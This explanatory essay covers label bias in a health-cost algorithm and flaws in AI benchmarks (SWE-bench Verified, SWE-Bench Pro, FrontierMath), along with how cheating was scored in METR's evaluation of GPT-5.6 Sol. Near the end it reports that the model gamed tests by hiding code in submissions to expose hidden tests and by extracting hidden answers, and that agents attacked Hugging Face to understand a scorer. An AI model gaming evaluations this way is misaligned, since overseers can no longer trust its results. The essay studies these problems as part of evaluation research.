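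Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the marginal patients were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those getting extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Strict cutoffs can magnify modest differences between groups this way. If 3% of people on a bell curve are above the cutoff, moving everyone up by half a standard deviation raises that to about 8%.

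The researchers took their findings to the algorithm's maker, which confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of them worked. The researchers and the company tried a new label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. It reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

Part of that improvement is to be expected. NIHCM reports that the researchers judged alternative algorithms by how many extra chronic conditions Black patients still had at the same score, and a label that includes chronic conditions should do well on that test. The number of conditions is a better proxy for need, but it is still a proxy. If Black patients see doctors less often, they may have more undiagnosed illnesses, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one. Health systems also assume that the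 sickest patients benefit most from the extra help, which this comparison doesn't test.

The researchers offered free help to others who wanted to remove bias from health algorithms. The 2023 SCAN slides report that later audits found bias "almost everywhere we looked", including in systems that predict disease and guide operational decisions.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the health-cost case to examine which facts about a patient an algorithm should use. When the label is biased, using more facts can make the algorithm worse at ranking patients by how sick they are. Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions, and a year's care costs $2,000 per condition for the one who lives near a clinic and $1,500 for the one who lives far away. An algorithm given only their conditions might predict $7,000 for both. If it is also given the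 distance, it can correctly predict $8,000 and $6,000. Its cost predictions are now perfect, but it ranks the patient near the clinic above the equally sick patient who lives far away.

### Tests that reject working code

Labels also determine how people judge finished AI systems. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models, in which "solved" or "not solved" stands in for ability. In the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, each task starts from a reported issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code and must write a fix. It gets credit only if its fix passes hidden tests, which mostly come from the project's own fix for the issue.

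OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 earlier problems and keeping 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a stricter audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

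In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one problem was to make a program read Python's type hints. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one case, a project had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested all three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

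The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a model often failed them. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The 362 problems OpenAI didn't audit are less likely to have tests that reject good answers, since o3 consistently passed them. But a model can pass consistently because a test is too lenient, and an audit of problems the model often failed will seldom find such tests.

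Even 82 flawed problems can matter a lot once models are good. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures. If a model with that score failed all 82 flawed problems, only about 13 of its failures would be evidence of its limits. An imperfect check makes failures unreliable when correct answers are common, just as it makes passes unreliable when they are rare.

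### Passes that don't show ability

OpenAI also found that models passed some problems for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. The benchmark has 500 problems, so 31 account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

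To look for other leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the answers, so a second model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so for one task when given only its ID. In these cases the model's code may be correct and deserve to pass, but a pass is poor evidence that the model could fix an unfamiliar bug.

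OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models went from solving 23.3% of the 731 public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently of the agents, and their review classed 249 as broken. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the public tasks are broken lies between the two results.

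The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little of the requested feature and so can let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true shares could be higher.

Models can pass tasks labelled "broken". A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, but the agents' review left only 531 tasks unbroken, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 tasks that the review classed as broken, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of those fixes may have been incomplete, while others may have been right despite a vague description. Models may also have found the answers elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had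 already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' recorded histories.

A faulty test can raise or lower a model's score, depending on whether it accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones. Suppose the tests for 20% of a benchmark's tasks reject every answer, those for another 5% accept every answer, and the rest are perfect. A model that can solve half the tasks will score 5% + 0.75 × 50% = 42.5%, and one that can solve them all will score 80%. These wrong labels lower both scores and shrink the gap between the models from 50 points to 37.5, but they don't change the order. Leaked answers can change the order, because they help only the models that have seen them.

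### Correcting the answers to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if that answer matches the stored answer and none otherwise. If the stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no point, but a model that makes the same mistake as the problem's author gets one.

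Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before Epoch AI added it to the FrontierMath benchmark, and a second review of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the results, Epoch released a corrected version in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch removed seven of the 50 problems and corrected 12.

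The random sample avoided the selection problem in OpenAI's audits, but it still gave a much lower figure than the later review. The two reviews may have counted different things as errors. A second mathematician with limited time also probably misses many of the mistakes that the first one missed, and random sampling can't correct for that.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays Epoch's finding that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. One would expect this if the faulty problems had mostly marked correct answers wrong for every model. The old scores would usually have been good enough for choosing the best model, but they underestimated how much mathematics AI could do.

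In September 2026 Epoch AI announced a set of 68 problems that removes one source of error by requiring models to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The remaining risk is that the formal version of a problem differs from the intended one. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out "greater than 2", a model could disprove the statement by pointing to the number 2, and the computer would correctly accept the proof. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already formalised 50 of the 68 statements. AI wrote the other 18, and Epoch warns that errors may remain.

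### Three time horizons for one model

Even with a correct answer key, evaluators have to decide how to score a model that breaks the rules. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

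METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depends on how these attempts are labeled.

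| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

A few tasks can have this much influence because the test suite contains few long ones. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. Suppose a model solves two of those five without cheating, cheats on two and fails one. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the cheating attempts are left out and 80% if they count as success. The first rate would suggest a time horizon below 16 hours, and the other two a time horizon above it.

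Each treatment also has its own bias. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual method, suits someone who wants to know how often a model does what it is told. But it can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to working it out. Leaving the attempts out would be fair if they were a random sample, but here it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

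Depending on which of the three figures is used, GPT-5.6 Sol could rank below or far above Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had earlier reached at least 16 hours. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI supplied those benchmark scores, which also depend on labels.

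METR also points out that how instructions are worded can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate can change even if the model hasn't. Agents can also target the scoring itself. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, their main aim seemed to be to understand how an automated scorer worked.

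### Who runs the audits

The organisations behind these audits often have an interest in the results. OpenAI's models compete on the coding benchmarks that it audited, and it gains if people blame failures on the tests. But not all the findings favoured it, because the leaked answers cast doubt on its models' high scores and the flawed problems had passed its own earlier review. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

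METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR writes that this review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Obermeyer and colleagues had more independence from the company whose product they studied. Outsiders rarely get such access to a company's system, because companies generally keep their algorithms secret and don't share the training data.

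The audits also provide little evidence of how common faulty labels are. Finding faults "almost everywhere we looked" doesn't establish a rate, because the result depends on where the researchers looked and how many sound systems they found. OpenAI started its first audit because progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed and it wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible. Benchmarks that raise no suspicion are less likely to be audited, and auditors who find nothing wrong may have less reason to publish. Estimating how often labels work would require choosing benchmarks and training labels at random, checking them thoroughly, and reporting all the results, including the sound ones.
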